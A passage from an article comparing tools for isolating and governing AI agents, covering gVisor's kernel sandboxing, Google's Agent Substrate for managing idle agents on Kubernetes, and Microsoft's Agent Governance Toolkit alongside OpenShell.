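gVisor works at a lower level. It provides its own implementation of Linux between a program and the host's kernel, so that the program has less direct contact with the real one. Perot and Chen place it between ordinary containers and virtual machines. Google released it in 2018, which gives it a much longer record than OpenShell. It addresses the danger of a kernel flaw, but it doesn't decide whether an agent may read from GitHub or write to it.

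Agent Substrate, another project that Google started, manages large numbers of agents on Kubernetes. It saves an idle agent's environment and frees its computing power until the agent has more work. Nvidia contributes to the project and is working with Google to integrate it with OpenShell, although the two companies compete in Agent Compute Engine.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit complements OpenShell more than it competes with it. A company that needs spending limits could use Microsoft's toolkit instead of writing a middleware service. The company would then have to maintain two sets of rules and make sure that staff who changed one also checked the other.
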